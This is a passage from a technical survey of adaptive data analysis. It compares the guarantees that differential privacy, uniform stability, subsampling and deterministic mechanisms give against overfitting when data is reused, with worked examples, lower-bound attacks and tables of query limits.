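The failure probability $\delta/\varepsilon$ cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Suppose records are drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, and an algorithm splits the sample into $1/\varepsilon$ blocks and publishes each block in full with probability $\delta$. This algorithm is $(0, \delta)$-private. Let $q$ equal 1 on the published records and 0 elsewhere. The population average of $q$ is zero, but its sample average is at least $\varepsilon$ whenever the algorithm publishes a block, which happens with probability at least $\delta/(2\varepsilon)$.

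### Redrawing the sample after the answers

*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler proof with better constants. Let $H$ be the full history of queries and answers, and let $S'$ be a new sample drawn from the conditional distribution of the original sample $S$ given $H$. The pair $(S', H)$ has the same joint distribution as $(S, H)$. So if the answers are close to the averages on $S$ with high probability, the same is true for $S'$.

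The mechanism fixed its answers before the redraw, so they can be close to the averages on $S'$ only if they are close to the conditional expectation of those averages given $H$. If the answers are within $\alpha$ of the sample averages with probability $1 - \beta$, then they are within $\alpha + c$ of the conditional expectations with probability at least $1 - \beta/c$. This follows from Markov's inequality and does not use privacy.

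Privacy ensures that the history hardly changes the distribution of any record. For $\delta = 0$, this follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\Pr[z_i = x \mid H]}{\Pr[z_i = x]} = \frac{\Pr[H \mid z_i = x]}{\Pr[H]} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The conditional expectation of every query is therefore within $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ of its population average, for every possible history. For $\delta > 0$ the distance is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2d$, except with probability $\delta/d$. Combining the two steps gives, for any $c, d > 0$,

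$$\Pr\Big[\max_j |a_j - q_j(P)| > \alpha + (e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + c + 2d\Big] \le \frac{\beta}{c} + \frac{\delta}{d},$$

where $a_j$ is the answer to $q_j$. This theorem bounds the errors of the answers, whereas the one from Bassily and colleagues also covers a private algorithm that outputs a query without answering it.

### About n² answers with Gaussian noise

The simplest private mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each sample average. One record changes each average by at most $1/n$, so it moves the vector of $k$ averages by a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{k}/n$. The combined $\varepsilon$ is therefore of order $\sqrt{k}/(n\sigma)$, up to logarithmic factors. More noise reduces this error term but adds error of order $\sigma$ to each answer. The two errors balance when both are of order $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ records can support about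 $\alpha^4 n^2$ queries with error $\alpha$. Equivalently, the analysis by Bassily and colleagues requires about $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$ records for $k$ queries, compared with $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^{2.5}$ in the earlier analysis by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues.

For a worked example, take a million records, 10,000 queries and $\sigma = 0.008$. Jung and colleagues use the formula

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln\big(\sqrt{\pi\rho}/\delta\big)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{k}{2n^2\sigma^2}.$$

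With $\delta = 2 \cdot 10^{-5}$, this gives $\rho \approx 0.000078$ and $\varepsilon \approx 0.046$, so the privacy term $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ is 0.047. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, all 10,000 noise values are below six standard deviations, or 0.048. The slack terms $c$ and $2d$ add 0.0024 at 95% confidence. The total is 0.097, so with 95% probability, every answer is within 0.1 of the population average, however the analyst chooses the queries.

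The table shows how many queries each method can support at this accuracy and confidence. The second column covers a mechanism that uses a fresh part of the data for every query. The last column gives the number of queries after which the attack with random bits makes exact averages fail.

| Records | Fresh data for each query | Gaussian noise | Exact averages fail by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,800 | 11,500 | 100,000 |
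| 10 million | 15,000 | 930,000 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 130,000 | 77 million | 10 million |

Gaussian noise guarantees more queries than fresh data in every row. But its guarantee exceeds the number of queries at which exact averages fail only somewhere above 10 million records, so for smaller datasets these figures do not prove that noise helps.

When the queries come in only a few rounds, other mechanisms can be more accurate than Gaussian noise. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe a bound for $k$ queries in $r$ rounds, where queries may depend only on answers from earlier rounds. The error is of order $r\sqrt{\log k}/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ for Gaussian noise. They also built a tool that estimates $r$ from the code of an analysis.

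### The reusable holdout

Analysts commonly guard against overfitting by keeping part of the data, the holdout set, for a final test. The test is valid once, but analysts often reuse the set after changing their model. In 2015 Dwork, Feldman, Hardt, Pitassi, Reingold and Roth proposed Thresholdout, a mechanism that makes the holdout set reusable. The analyst has full access to the training set but can query the holdout set only through Thresholdout. If a query's averages on the two sets differ by less than a noisy threshold, Thresholdout returns the training average. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with added noise.

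Most of the privacy loss comes from queries where the analyst has overfitted to the training set. So the number of queries can be exponential in $n$, provided few of them overfit.

They tested the mechanism on data with no signal. Each of 20,000 records had 10,000 independent standard normal attributes and a label of $+1$ or $-1$ from a fair coin, so the true accuracy of every classifier was 50%. Half the records formed the training set and half the holdout set. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each. The classifier was a vote among those with the strongest correlations in the training set.

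When the analyst used the holdout set directly, a classifier with 500 attributes appeared to be 63% accurate on it. Chance correlations explain this figure. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the filter by chance, with an average correlation of about 0.015 in the holdout set. Their votes then favour the correct label by 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4, so under a normal approximation the majority vote is correct 63% of the time. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, with a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

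In another test, 20 of the attributes had means shifted by 0.06 towards the label, so a vote among those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst could still find a useful classifier through Thresholdout, and the reported accuracy followed the accuracy on new data.

These results are much better than the theory can guarantee at this sample size. With 10,000 records, the formula of Jung and colleagues guarantees an error of 0.1 for only two queries with Gaussian noise. The experiments also tested only one analyst strategy, while the theorems cover every strategy.

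Liu and colleagues later compared Thresholdout, Gaussian noise and data splitting on their own programs. In an analysis that computed 400 correlations and then asked one query based on all of them, data splitting gave the smallest error. In an analysis with 400 rounds, Gaussian noise reduced the error.

### Why not many more than n² queries?

Randomized mechanisms cannot go far beyond $n^2$ queries in general. Hardt and Ullman (2014) and Steinke and Ullman (2015) proved this with attacks based on fingerprinting codes, which were invented to trace pirated digital content. For each query, the attacker draws a random number $p$ and gives every possible record the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The mechanism must answer with a number near $p$, but it can estimate $p$ only from the values on its own records, so its answers correlate with those values.

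The attacker scores every possible record by how well its values have matched the answers. A record in the sample influences each answer by about $1/n$, so after $k$ queries its score has drifted by about $k/n$. The scores also fluctuate randomly by about $\sqrt{k}$. Once $k$ is well above $n^2$, the drift is larger than the fluctuations and the attacker can identify the sample. A final query that equals 1 on exactly those records then has a sample average near 1 and a much smaller population average.

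A mechanism that could read the query in full would simply compute $p$ from all the possible records. To prevent this, the attacker encrypts each record's value with a key that is part of that record, so that the mechanism can decrypt only the values on its own sample. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, summarize the result: efficient randomized mechanisms can answer about $n^2$ queries, and without further assumptions no mechanism can answer many more. (Deterministic mechanisms can fail after about $n\log n$.)

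The limit does not apply if the set $Z$ of possible records is small enough relative to $n$. A private mechanism from 2010, private multiplicative weights, keeps an estimate of the whole distribution over $Z$ and corrects it when a query reveals a large error. According to Bassily and colleagues, it needs only about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log|Z|}\,\log k}{\alpha^3}$$

records, so $k$ can be exponential in $n$. But its running time grows with $|Z|$, which is $2^{100}$ for records with 100 yes-or-no attributes.

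*Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) proves that this sample size is optimal up to a factor of $\log(1/\alpha)$ for mechanisms whose answers are accurate on both the sample and the population. Earlier lower bounds were of order $\log(k)/\alpha^2$ and $\min\{\sqrt{k}, \sqrt{\log|Z|}\}/\alpha^2$. The new attack gives a lower bound in which the dependences on $|Z|$ and $k$ are multiplied together, and it takes only about $\log|Z|$ rounds. So no approach can improve much on differential privacy here unless its answers are inaccurate on the sample.

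Some mechanisms may be accurate on the population but not on the sample, because one could split the data and combine the parts in a way that matches the population better than the full sample does. For these mechanisms, the lower bound has $\alpha^2$ in place of $\alpha^3$, a tenfold gap at $\alpha = 0.1$. A similar gap remains for unlimited domains, where the upper bound is $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$ and the lower bound is $\sqrt{k}/\alpha$ without the assumption of accuracy on the sample. Lyu and Talwar do not close this gap, but their attack needs only about $\alpha^2 k$ rounds for $k$ queries.

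Knowledge about the population can also remove the limit. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) assumes that no record is more than $1/\lambda$ times as likely in the population as under a known reference distribution. This covers labelled data when we know the distribution of the inputs but not the labelling function. The number of records an efficient mechanism needs then grows only like $\log k$. The proof uses a union bound rather than differential privacy. The mechanism updates its internal estimate so rarely that a short description of the updates determines all the queries, and there are few enough such descriptions for the union bound to work.

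### Answers from random subsamples

Some mechanisms reach the $n^2$ limit even though their privacy parameters are too weak for the general theorems. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) shows that explicit noise is unnecessary if each query uses only a small random part of the data and has few possible outputs. If each query uses $w$ random records and has $r$ possible outputs, $k$ adaptive queries remain representative of the population as long as $n$ is at least a constant times $w\sqrt{kr}$.

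To answer a statistical query $q$, Blanc's mechanism draws $m$ records at random. Each record $z$ casts a vote, which is 1 with probability $q(z)$ and 0 otherwise, and the mechanism returns the share of votes for 1. The error is at most $\tau/2$ for $\tau \le \frac{1}{2}$, with probability $1-\beta$, if

$$m \approx \frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{\tau^2}, \qquad n \approx \frac{\sqrt{k\,\ln(k/\beta)\ln(1/\beta)}}{\tau^2},$$

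up to constants. The error is smaller when the population average is near 0 or 1. Each answer requires only about $n/\sqrt{k}$ records, so the mechanism is also fast. Since the guarantee applies to any analysis with small random inputs and short outputs, analysts can follow it as a rule of thumb without installing a mechanism.

Differential privacy is too strict for this analysis. If no record satisfies a yes-or-no query, the vote is always 0, but if one record is changed to satisfy it, the vote is 1 with probability $1/n$. Each vote is therefore private only with $\delta \ge 1/n$, as is the algorithm that publishes one random record. These $\delta$'s add up to at least 1 after $n$ votes, so the privacy theorems give no guarantee beyond about $n$ queries.

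Blanc averages over which record is removed. If only one record satisfies the query, removing it greatly changes the distribution of the vote, but a random removal picks that record with probability only $1/n$. The average effect, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the expected logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities), is about $1/n^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. These effects add up over adaptive queries and become large only after about $n^2$ votes.

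The restriction to few outputs is essential, because an algorithm that publishes a random record in full is just as stable in total variation as a one-bit vote, yet after about $n\log n$ runs it has probably published the entire sample. Blanc's mechanism prevents overfitting, but it does not protect individuals as differential privacy would.

### Correlated records

All these results require independent records. Without independence, even a single query fixed in advance can be impossible to answer. Suppose there are two possible populations. In both, all records equal ½ with probability one half. Otherwise, they all equal 0 in the first population and 1 in the second. When all records equal ½, no mechanism can determine from them whether the population average is ¼ or ¾.

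In 2016, Bassily and Freund proposed allowing only concentrated queries. A query is concentrated if its average on a fresh sample is within $\tau$ of its population average, except with a small probability $\eta$. For independent records, every statistical query is concentrated with $\tau$ of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. If all queries were fixed before the sample was drawn, the sample averages would be accurate by definition.

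Correlation reduces the number of adaptive queries that can be answered from $n^2$ to about $n$, at least for mechanisms that add noise from a fixed distribution to sample averages. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) proves this with samples that contain only $1/\tau$ distinct records, each repeated $\tau n$ times and drawn from its own part of the domain. A query that is nonzero on only one part has an average between 0 and $\tau$, so it is concentrated. But its answer reveals information about the repeated record in that part, and an attacker eventually recovers the sample. With $\tau = 1/\sqrt{n}$ there are only $\sqrt{n}$ distinct records, so a limit quadratic in the number of distinct records is about $n$.

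Rapoport and colleagues also prove that noise is enough for almost that many queries, provided $\eta$ is below about $1/k$. They compare the real mechanism with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the population averages. For a concentrated query, the sample and population averages differ by at most $\tau$, so the noise makes the two mechanisms' answers hard to tell apart, as it does for neighbouring datasets. By composition, this stays true for about $1/\tau^2$ queries. When the records are independent, the noise in the usual privacy argument has to hide only a change of $1/n$, so that argument works for about $n^2$ queries.

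### Why neither guarantee contains the other

In 2019 Feldman and Vondrák wrote that they did not know how to relate the bounds for private algorithms to those for uniformly stable ones. Differential privacy and uniform stability both limit the worst-case effect of one record, but they apply to different objects.

The bounds for uniform stability cover only the loss function in the definition, so a stable algorithm's guarantee can fail for a new query computed from its output. Let the records be whole numbers between 1 and some $N$ much larger than $n$, and let the first query be $q(z) = (n+1)^{-z}$. Replacing one record changes the exact sample average by less than $1/n$. But if we multiply this average by $n$ and write it in base $n+1$, its digits give the number of times each value occurs in the sample. The analyst can then query the share of records whose value occurs in the sample, which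 is 1 in the sample and at most $n/N$ in a uniform population. Differential privacy prevents such a gap for every query computed from the output, because post-processing preserves privacy, and composition extends the protection to later analyses.

The two guarantees also differ in how they account for an algorithm's coin flips. Suppose an algorithm returns a fixed model 99.9% of the time and otherwise a model that has memorized the sample. For any loss in $[0,1]$, its expected loss over the coin flips is stable with $\gamma = 0.001$, so a bound for that expected loss can be strong. But one run in 1,000 releases the memorizing model, whose gap may be close to 1. The theorem for private algorithms includes such runs in its failure probability. Feldman and Vondrák apply their stability bound to private prediction, where the expected loss over the coin flips is the natural measure of error.

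For pure differential privacy, the generalization theorem is also stronger at high confidence. An $\varepsilon$-private algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for every $\delta > 0$, so we can choose $\delta$ to match any failure probability $\beta$. For small enough $\varepsilon$ and large enough $n$, the gap is then at most

$$18\max\left\{\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\beta)}{n}}\right\}$$

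with probability at least $1 - \beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is not multiplied by $\log(1/\beta)$. In the bound for uniform stability, $\gamma$ is, and the matching lower bounds show that this factor is unavoidable. No theorem that used only $\gamma$ could therefore imply the result for private algorithms.

Conversely, an ordinary regularized minimizer is deterministic, so the privacy theorem does not apply to it unless we first add noise to the model. The stability bound applies directly, with $\gamma = 0.0002$ for a million records and the earlier settings.

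## Can a deterministic stable algorithm protect reused data?

Uniform stability does not protect data that analysts reuse. Even if a deterministic algorithm has $\gamma$ of order $1/n$, the best level a useful algorithm can have, a later analysis of its output can overfit almost completely. A tighter definition of stability would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026 that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic mechanism fail within about $n\log n$ adaptive queries, whereas randomized mechanisms can answer about $n^2$.

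### A dataset hidden in small digits

The digits of an exact sample average can reveal the whole sample, and the same trick works with the predictions of a stable model. Take 1,000 training records of 64 bits each, and a predictor $f_S$ whose predictions change by at most 0.001 when one record changes. The loss is the distance between the prediction and the true label. Now modify the predictor so that it rounds each prediction down to a multiple of $g = 2^{-11} \approx 0.0005$ and uses the remaining binary digits to store the training set:

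$$\tilde f_S(x) = g\left\lfloor \frac{f_S(x)}{g} \right\rfloor + g\,c(S).$$

Here $c(S)$ is the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the 64,000 bits of the dataset. The new prediction is always within $g$ of the old one, so the modified predictor has uniform stability below 0.002 and its loss is at most 0.0005 higher. The generalization bounds for stable algorithms therefore still apply to it.

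Anyone who sees a single exact prediction can divide it by $g$ and read the dataset from the digits after the decimal point. They can then define the function $h$ that equals 1 on the training records and 0 elsewhere. The sample average of $h$ is 1. If no record has a probability above one in a billion, the population average of $h$ is at most one in a million, so the gap between the two averages is almost 1.

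The example also works with standard double-precision numbers instead of numbers with 64,000 digits. Double-precision numbers between ½ and 1 have 42 binary digits below $2^{-11}$. The predictor could spread the dataset over these digits in its answers to 1,524 agreed inputs, and each answer would still be within $g$ of the original.

Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, point out that the usual definition of generalization allows a learner to encode its whole training set in its output. Uniform stability limits the size of a change in the loss, but a decoder can magnify a change of any size. As Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022) put it in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, uniform stability "is not closed under post-processing".

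To exclude the hidden digits, we could require stability for every loss function at once. That condition is equivalent to $(0, \gamma)$-differential privacy, and for $\gamma < 1$ the only deterministic algorithms that satisfy it are constant.

### A thousand exact averages

Rounding every output would erase the hidden digits but would not make repeated use safe. The next example has no hidden digits. It uses only averages of $\pm 1$ values, and each average has $n + 1$ possible values. The attack works like the earlier one with random bits, except that the final vote gives more weight to more extreme answers.

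An analyst prepares $k$ queries in advance. For each one, the analyst flips a fair coin for every possible record and assigns it $+1$ or $-1$. The mechanism releases the exact sample averages

$$a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_j(z_i), \qquad j = 1, \dots, k.$$

Each average has sensitivity $2/n$. The analyst then gives every possible record $z$ a score, in which each query counts in proportion to its answer:

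$$s(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\, q_j(z).$$

A record that is not in the sample has random signs unrelated to the answers. Its score has mean 0 and standard deviation about $\sqrt{k/n}$. For a training record $z_i$, each answer $a_j$ contains the term $q_j(z_i)/n$. Multiplying that term by $q_j(z_i)$ always gives $+1/n$, so

$$s(z_i) = \frac{k}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{l \neq i} q_j(z_i)\,q_j(z_l).$$

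The double sum adds up $k(n-1)$ fair random signs, so the second term has mean 0 and standard deviation about $\sqrt{k/n}$. By a normal approximation, the score of a training record is positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

With $n = k = 1{,}000$ this is $\Phi(1)$, or about 84%, compared with 50% for new records. The analyst's last query equals 1 where the score is positive, so its sample average is 0.84 and its population average is 0.50. With 4,000 queries the sample average rises to 0.98.

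Replacing one training record changes each answer by at most 0.002. These changes all lower that record's own score, by a total of about 1, or one standard deviation. For an unrelated record, the changes mostly cancel, and the score moves by only about 0.04. Uniform stability limits the size of each of the thousand changes but not how they combine.

Rounding the answers gives little protection. Suppose the mechanism rounds every answer to a multiple of 0.1. The analyst can build queries from biased coins that give $+1$ with probability 0.525, so each query has a population average of 0.05, halfway between two multiples. The analyst can then tell from the rounded answer, 0 or 0.1, whether the sample average is below or above the population average. A vote based on the directions of those 1,000 deviations still gives about 79% of training records a positive score.

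Independent Gaussian noise is more effective. If each answer has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of training records with positive scores becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{k/n}}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2 n}}\right).$$

For $n = k = 1{,}000$ this is 70% with $\sigma = 0.05$ and 62% with $\sigma = 0.1$. The advantage over rounding grows with the sample size. When $\sigma^2 n$ is large, the analyst needs about $\sigma^2n^2$ queries to reach 84%, compared with $n$ for exact averages.

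*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) studies an analyst who learns how strongly each of $k$ random features correlates with a random label and then makes one more query. The paper works out which final query causes the largest root-mean-square error and tests it on answers with added Gaussian noise. With 5,000 records and up to 50,000 queries, the error was within a factor of 2.5 of the paper's upper bound, which holds for any analyst.

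An analyst could carry out this attack by accident, because combining many weak predictors in a weighted vote is a standard method in machine learning. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, note that their version of the attack combines its queries by effectively the same rule as the learning algorithm AdaBoost. They also found that the attack causes less overfitting when there are many classes. On ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, their best attack overfitted by about 3% after 5,000 queries, and it needed the scores of a good existing model.

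An algorithm satisfies post hoc generalization if nobody who sees its output can find a statistic on which the sample and the population differ much. This guarantee survives all post-processing but can fail under composition. In *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*, Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018) proved that several algorithms can each satisfy it while their combined output on the same data does not.

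### Ruling out a tenth of the datasets at a time

Cohen and colleagues rule out deterministic defences cleverer than rounding, starting with what they call natural mechanisms. A natural mechanism's answer depends only on the query's values on the sample, $q(z_1), \dots, q(z_n)$, and on the interaction so far. Exact averages, rounded averages and medians of block averages are all natural.

Let the population be uniform over $N = 20n$ points. The analyst knows the population and the mechanism but not the sample. Since the mechanism is deterministic, the analyst can simulate it on all $N^n$ possible datasets and discard those that would have produced a different answer, which never removes the true sample. Call an answer accurate if it is within 0.1 of the population average. In each round, the analyst looks for a query for which every accurate answer would eliminate at least a tenth of the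 remaining datasets.

To find one, the analyst first lists the common points, which appear in at least 80% of the surviving datasets. There are at most $5n/4$ of them, because each dataset contains only $n$ points. The analyst then considers a sequence of queries that starts with the query equal to 1 on the common points and 0 elsewhere. Each later query switches one more point from 0 to 1, until the last equals 1 everywhere.

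The first query has a population average of at most $1/16$, so an accurate answer is below 0.2. An accurate answer to the last query is at least 0.9. If at least a tenth of the surviving datasets would lead to an inaccurate answer to either of these queries, the analyst asks that query. The mechanism then either answers inaccurately or eliminates those datasets by answering accurately.

Otherwise, on almost all surviving datasets, the answer is below ½ at the start of the sequence and above ½ at the end. The majority of answers must therefore switch from below ½ to above ½ between two consecutive queries, $q$ and $q'$, which differ at a single point $z$. Since $z$ is not a common point, more than 20% of the surviving datasets do not contain it, and on those datasets a natural mechanism must give the same answer to $q$ and $q'$.

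One of these two queries is guaranteed to eliminate at least a tenth of the surviving datasets. Suppose $q$ is not. Then more than 90% of the surviving datasets lead to the same answer $a$, which must be at most ½. More than 10% of the surviving datasets both lead to $a$ and lack the point $z$, so they lead to $a$ again when the analyst asks $q'$. An answer to $q'$ above ½ eliminates all of those datasets, and an answer of at most ½ eliminates the majority that would have led to an answer above ½.

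The number of surviving datasets therefore shrinks by a factor of at least $10/9$ per query, and the mechanism must fail after about

$$\log_{10/9}(N^n) = \frac{n\ln(20n)}{\ln(10/9)}$$

queries, which is 94,000 for 1,000 records. If only the true sample is left, its points are exactly the common points. Switching on other points cannot change the mechanism's answer, so the answer to the first or the last query of the sequence must be wrong.

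Gaussian noise defeats this attack because any dataset could then have produced any answer, so an answer makes some datasets less likely but can't rule any out.

### Mechanisms that use the whole query

A mechanism can also use the query's values at points outside its sample. If the population were known to be uniform over the domain, the mechanism could ignore the data and average the query over all points. It could also compute something that looks like noise from the full list of the query's values. Switching the query's value at one point would then change the answer on every dataset, and the argument about $q$ and $q'$ would no longer work.

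To prevent this, the analyst hides the population in a much larger domain, a grid with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. Each row contains one real point at a random position, and the population is uniform over these $N$ points. The analyst knows all the positions, but the mechanism receives only those in its sample. For each query, the analyst sets the values at the real points as before and fills the rest of the grid with fair coin flips.

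When the analyst switches the real point in row $i$, every dataset without that point should still lead to an answer on the same side of ½. There are $d = (N-1)^n$ such datasets, counting all ordered samples from the other rows, so we can record the sides as a list $Y$ of $d$ bits. If $X_1, \dots, X_M$ are the random values in row $i$, written as signs, then the total variation distance between the distributions of $Y$ given $X_u = -1$ and given $X_u = 1$ satisfies

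$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{u=1}^{M} \mathrm{TV}\big(Y \mid X_u = -1,\ Y \mid X_u = 1\big) \le \sqrt{\frac{2d}{M}}.$$

When $M$ is much larger than $d$, a typical position in the row has almost no effect on the list. To prove this, suppose we guess each sign from $Y$ as accurately as possible. The sum of the $M$ distances equals our expected score, where the score is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones. Since $Y$ has at most $2^d$ values, there are at most $2^d$ different strings of guesses. By a standard inequality, the highest score that any of $2^d$ fixed strings gets against $M$ random signs is at most $\sqrt{2Md\ln 2}$ in expectation.

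Because the real point is at a random position, switching it rarely has to change the list. The analyst draws the coin flips for $q$ and $q'$ jointly so that the two lists agree as often as possible. When they agree, the mechanism behaves like a natural one for the purposes of the attack.

Later rounds are harder because earlier queries may reveal where the real points are. Cohen and colleagues compare the analyst's queries with completely random grids. Any given query is at most $D = (N+1)2^N$ times as likely as it would be if every value were a coin flip, so a history of $j$ queries is at most $D^j$ times as likely. If $M$ is large enough, the attack succeeds with probability at least 199/200 despite this factor.

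They used ChatGPT (Astra 6) to obtain this general proof, then edited and verified it themselves.

This attack shows what is possible in principle, but nobody could run it. Each record needs on the order of $n^2\log n$ bits. For $n = 1{,}000$, the explicit formula gives 3.8 billion bits per record, or about 470 megabytes. The analyst would also have to simulate the mechanism on $20{,}000^{1{,}000}$ datasets.

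The advantage of randomness over determinism is also asymptotic. With the constants in the published proofs, Gaussian noise is guaranteed to support more queries than the deterministic limit at an error of 0.1 only when the dataset has at least tens of billions of records. Using fresh records for every query is deterministic and already supports about $n/\log n$ queries, so the theorem implies that no deterministic mechanism can improve on that method by more than logarithmic factors against such an analyst.

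### How many random bits are enough?

A mechanism might try to get by with a short secret seed, from which it computes all its noise. Cohen and colleagues extend the attack to mechanisms with $b$ random bits. For each fixed seed the mechanism is deterministic, so the analyst keeps a list of all pairs of a dataset and a seed. The list starts with $2^bN^n$ entries, and each query still eliminates at least a tenth of those that remain. The mechanism fails after

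$$O(n\log n + b)$$

queries, with probability at least 9/10, on a domain with about $n^2\log n + nb$ bits per record.

Each random bit therefore adds at most about 6.6 queries to the limit. For 1,000 records, a 128-bit seed raises the limit from about 94,000 to about 94,800. A mechanism needs at least on the order of $n^2$ random bits to answer $n^2$ queries from an analyst with unlimited computing power. The Gaussian mechanism meets this requirement by adding fresh noise to every answer.

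### Where deterministic mechanisms work

The lower bound applies when the analyst has unlimited computing power and the domain is very large. If either condition is dropped, deterministic mechanisms can answer many more queries. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and assumes a fixed accuracy.

| Setting | Deterministic mechanisms | Randomized mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited analyst, very large domain | $n$ | $n^2$ |
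| Efficient analyst | $n^2$, with pseudorandom noise | $n^2$ |
| Small domain $Z$, slow mechanism | $\exp(n/\log\lvert Z\rvert)$ | $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log\lvert Z\rvert})$ |

A deterministic mechanism facing an efficient analyst can take its randomness from the sample. Cohen and colleagues describe one that uses half of the data to make a seed. It divides these records into blocks and compares the first half of each block with the second half in dictionary order. The bit is 1 if the first half comes earlier and 0 if it comes later. The records are independent draws, so both orders are equally likely and each bit is a fair coin flip. This gives about $\sqrt{n/2}$ random bits.

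The method fails if the two halves of a block are identical, which is unlikely unless one value dominates the data. If one value makes up at least 95% of the records, the mechanism skips the seed and answers every query by evaluating it on that value. These answers are accurate to within 0.1 because, with high probability, the value makes up at least 90% of the population.

Otherwise, a pseudorandom generator stretches the seed into a long string that no efficient computation can distinguish from coin flips. The mechanism uses this string as the randomness for a standard noisy mechanism on the other half of the data. If an efficient analyst could make the mechanism fail, we could use that analyst to distinguish the string from coin flips. So under the standard cryptographic assumption that such generators exist, the mechanism answers about $n^2$ queries.

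This protection does not come from uniform stability. The mechanism improves on answering with exact averages, but it is less stable, because replacing one record can flip a bit of the seed and so change all the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.008, each answer then typically changes by about 0.01. With a million records, the exact average would change by at most 0.000001.

The mechanism also isn't differentially private. Someone who knows all the records but one can run it on each candidate for the missing record and compare the results with the published answers. This takes little computing power. The mechanism prevents overfitting because an analyst normally doesn't know the sample, but differential privacy must hold even against someone who knows almost all of it.

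On small domains, some deterministic mechanisms can withstand even an unlimited analyst. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* reports that the median mechanism, which Roth and Roughgarden introduced in 2010 for private data, works without its noise if the sample size is about

$$\frac{\log k \cdot \log|Z|}{\alpha^4}.$$

The mechanism keeps a collection of small candidate datasets and normally answers with the median of their averages. If the median is far from the sample average, it answers with a rounded sample average instead and discards the candidates that disagree, which are at least half of those remaining. This repeated halving, which also helps the analyst in the lower bound, limits how many times the mechanism can give a rounded sample average. There are therefore few possible sequences of answers, and a union bound covers all of them.

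This does not contradict the attack on natural mechanisms, which needs only $20n$ points. The median mechanism isn't natural, because it evaluates each query on candidate datasets that contain points outside the sample. Any deterministic mechanism that answers many more than $n\log n$ queries on a small domain must also use points outside the sample.

A deterministic mechanism can also protect reused data if it offers a weaker guarantee. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed in 2015 for machine-learning competition leaderboards, reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, so most submissions reveal very little about the data. Feldman and colleagues give the error of the leading score as about $(\log k)^{2/3}/n^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions. The lower bound doesn't apply because the Ladder doesn't estimate the accuracy of every submission.

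Some learners protect against overfitting because their output depends on only a few training records. Cummings and colleagues prove that this protection survives post-processing and that such learners, which include support vector machines, can be combined adaptively. One such learner publishes a threshold on the real line at the largest training point labelled 0. This reveals only one record, which is not enough to overfit a large sample, yet the learner is neither differentially private nor uniformly stable in any useful sense.

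### Is uniform stability a deterministic version of privacy?

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, write that uniform stability "can be thought of as a deterministic version of Differential Privacy". This description is fair for their purpose of bounding the generalization gap of one training run under one loss function.

The description is misleading when people reuse the data, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing and composition, while uniform stability is preserved under neither. Requiring a smaller $\gamma$ would not help, since the exact sample average already has sensitivity $1/n$, which is about as low as is useful.

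The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also limits what any replacement condition for deterministic mechanisms could achieve. Suppose someone proved that every deterministic mechanism that satisfies a new condition and is accurate on its sample can answer about $n^2$ adaptive queries, for every analyst and every domain. For large $n$, no deterministic mechanism could both satisfy the condition and be accurate on its sample, because the analyst's attack would make it fail after far fewer queries. A deterministic counterpart to this guarantee would have to restrict the analyst's computing power or the domain, as the pseudorandom mechanism and the median mechanism do.

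## Which stability conditions come closest to differential privacy?

Perfect generalization, bounded max-information and replicability come closest to differential privacy. All three require an algorithm to behave similarly on independent samples from the same population. For a broad class of statistical problems, a solution that satisfies differential privacy or any of these three conditions can be converted into one that satisfies any of the others, using at most about the square of the original number of records. Some of these conversions take impractically long to compute. Uniform stability is not in this group because some problems have uniformly stable solutions but no differentially private ones.

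### What each condition compares

Stability conditions differ in what they compare and in whether they must hold for every dataset.

| Compared quantities | Every dataset | Average or typical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Losses after one record changes | Uniform stability | Average stability of the loss |
| Predictions after one record changes | Private prediction | |
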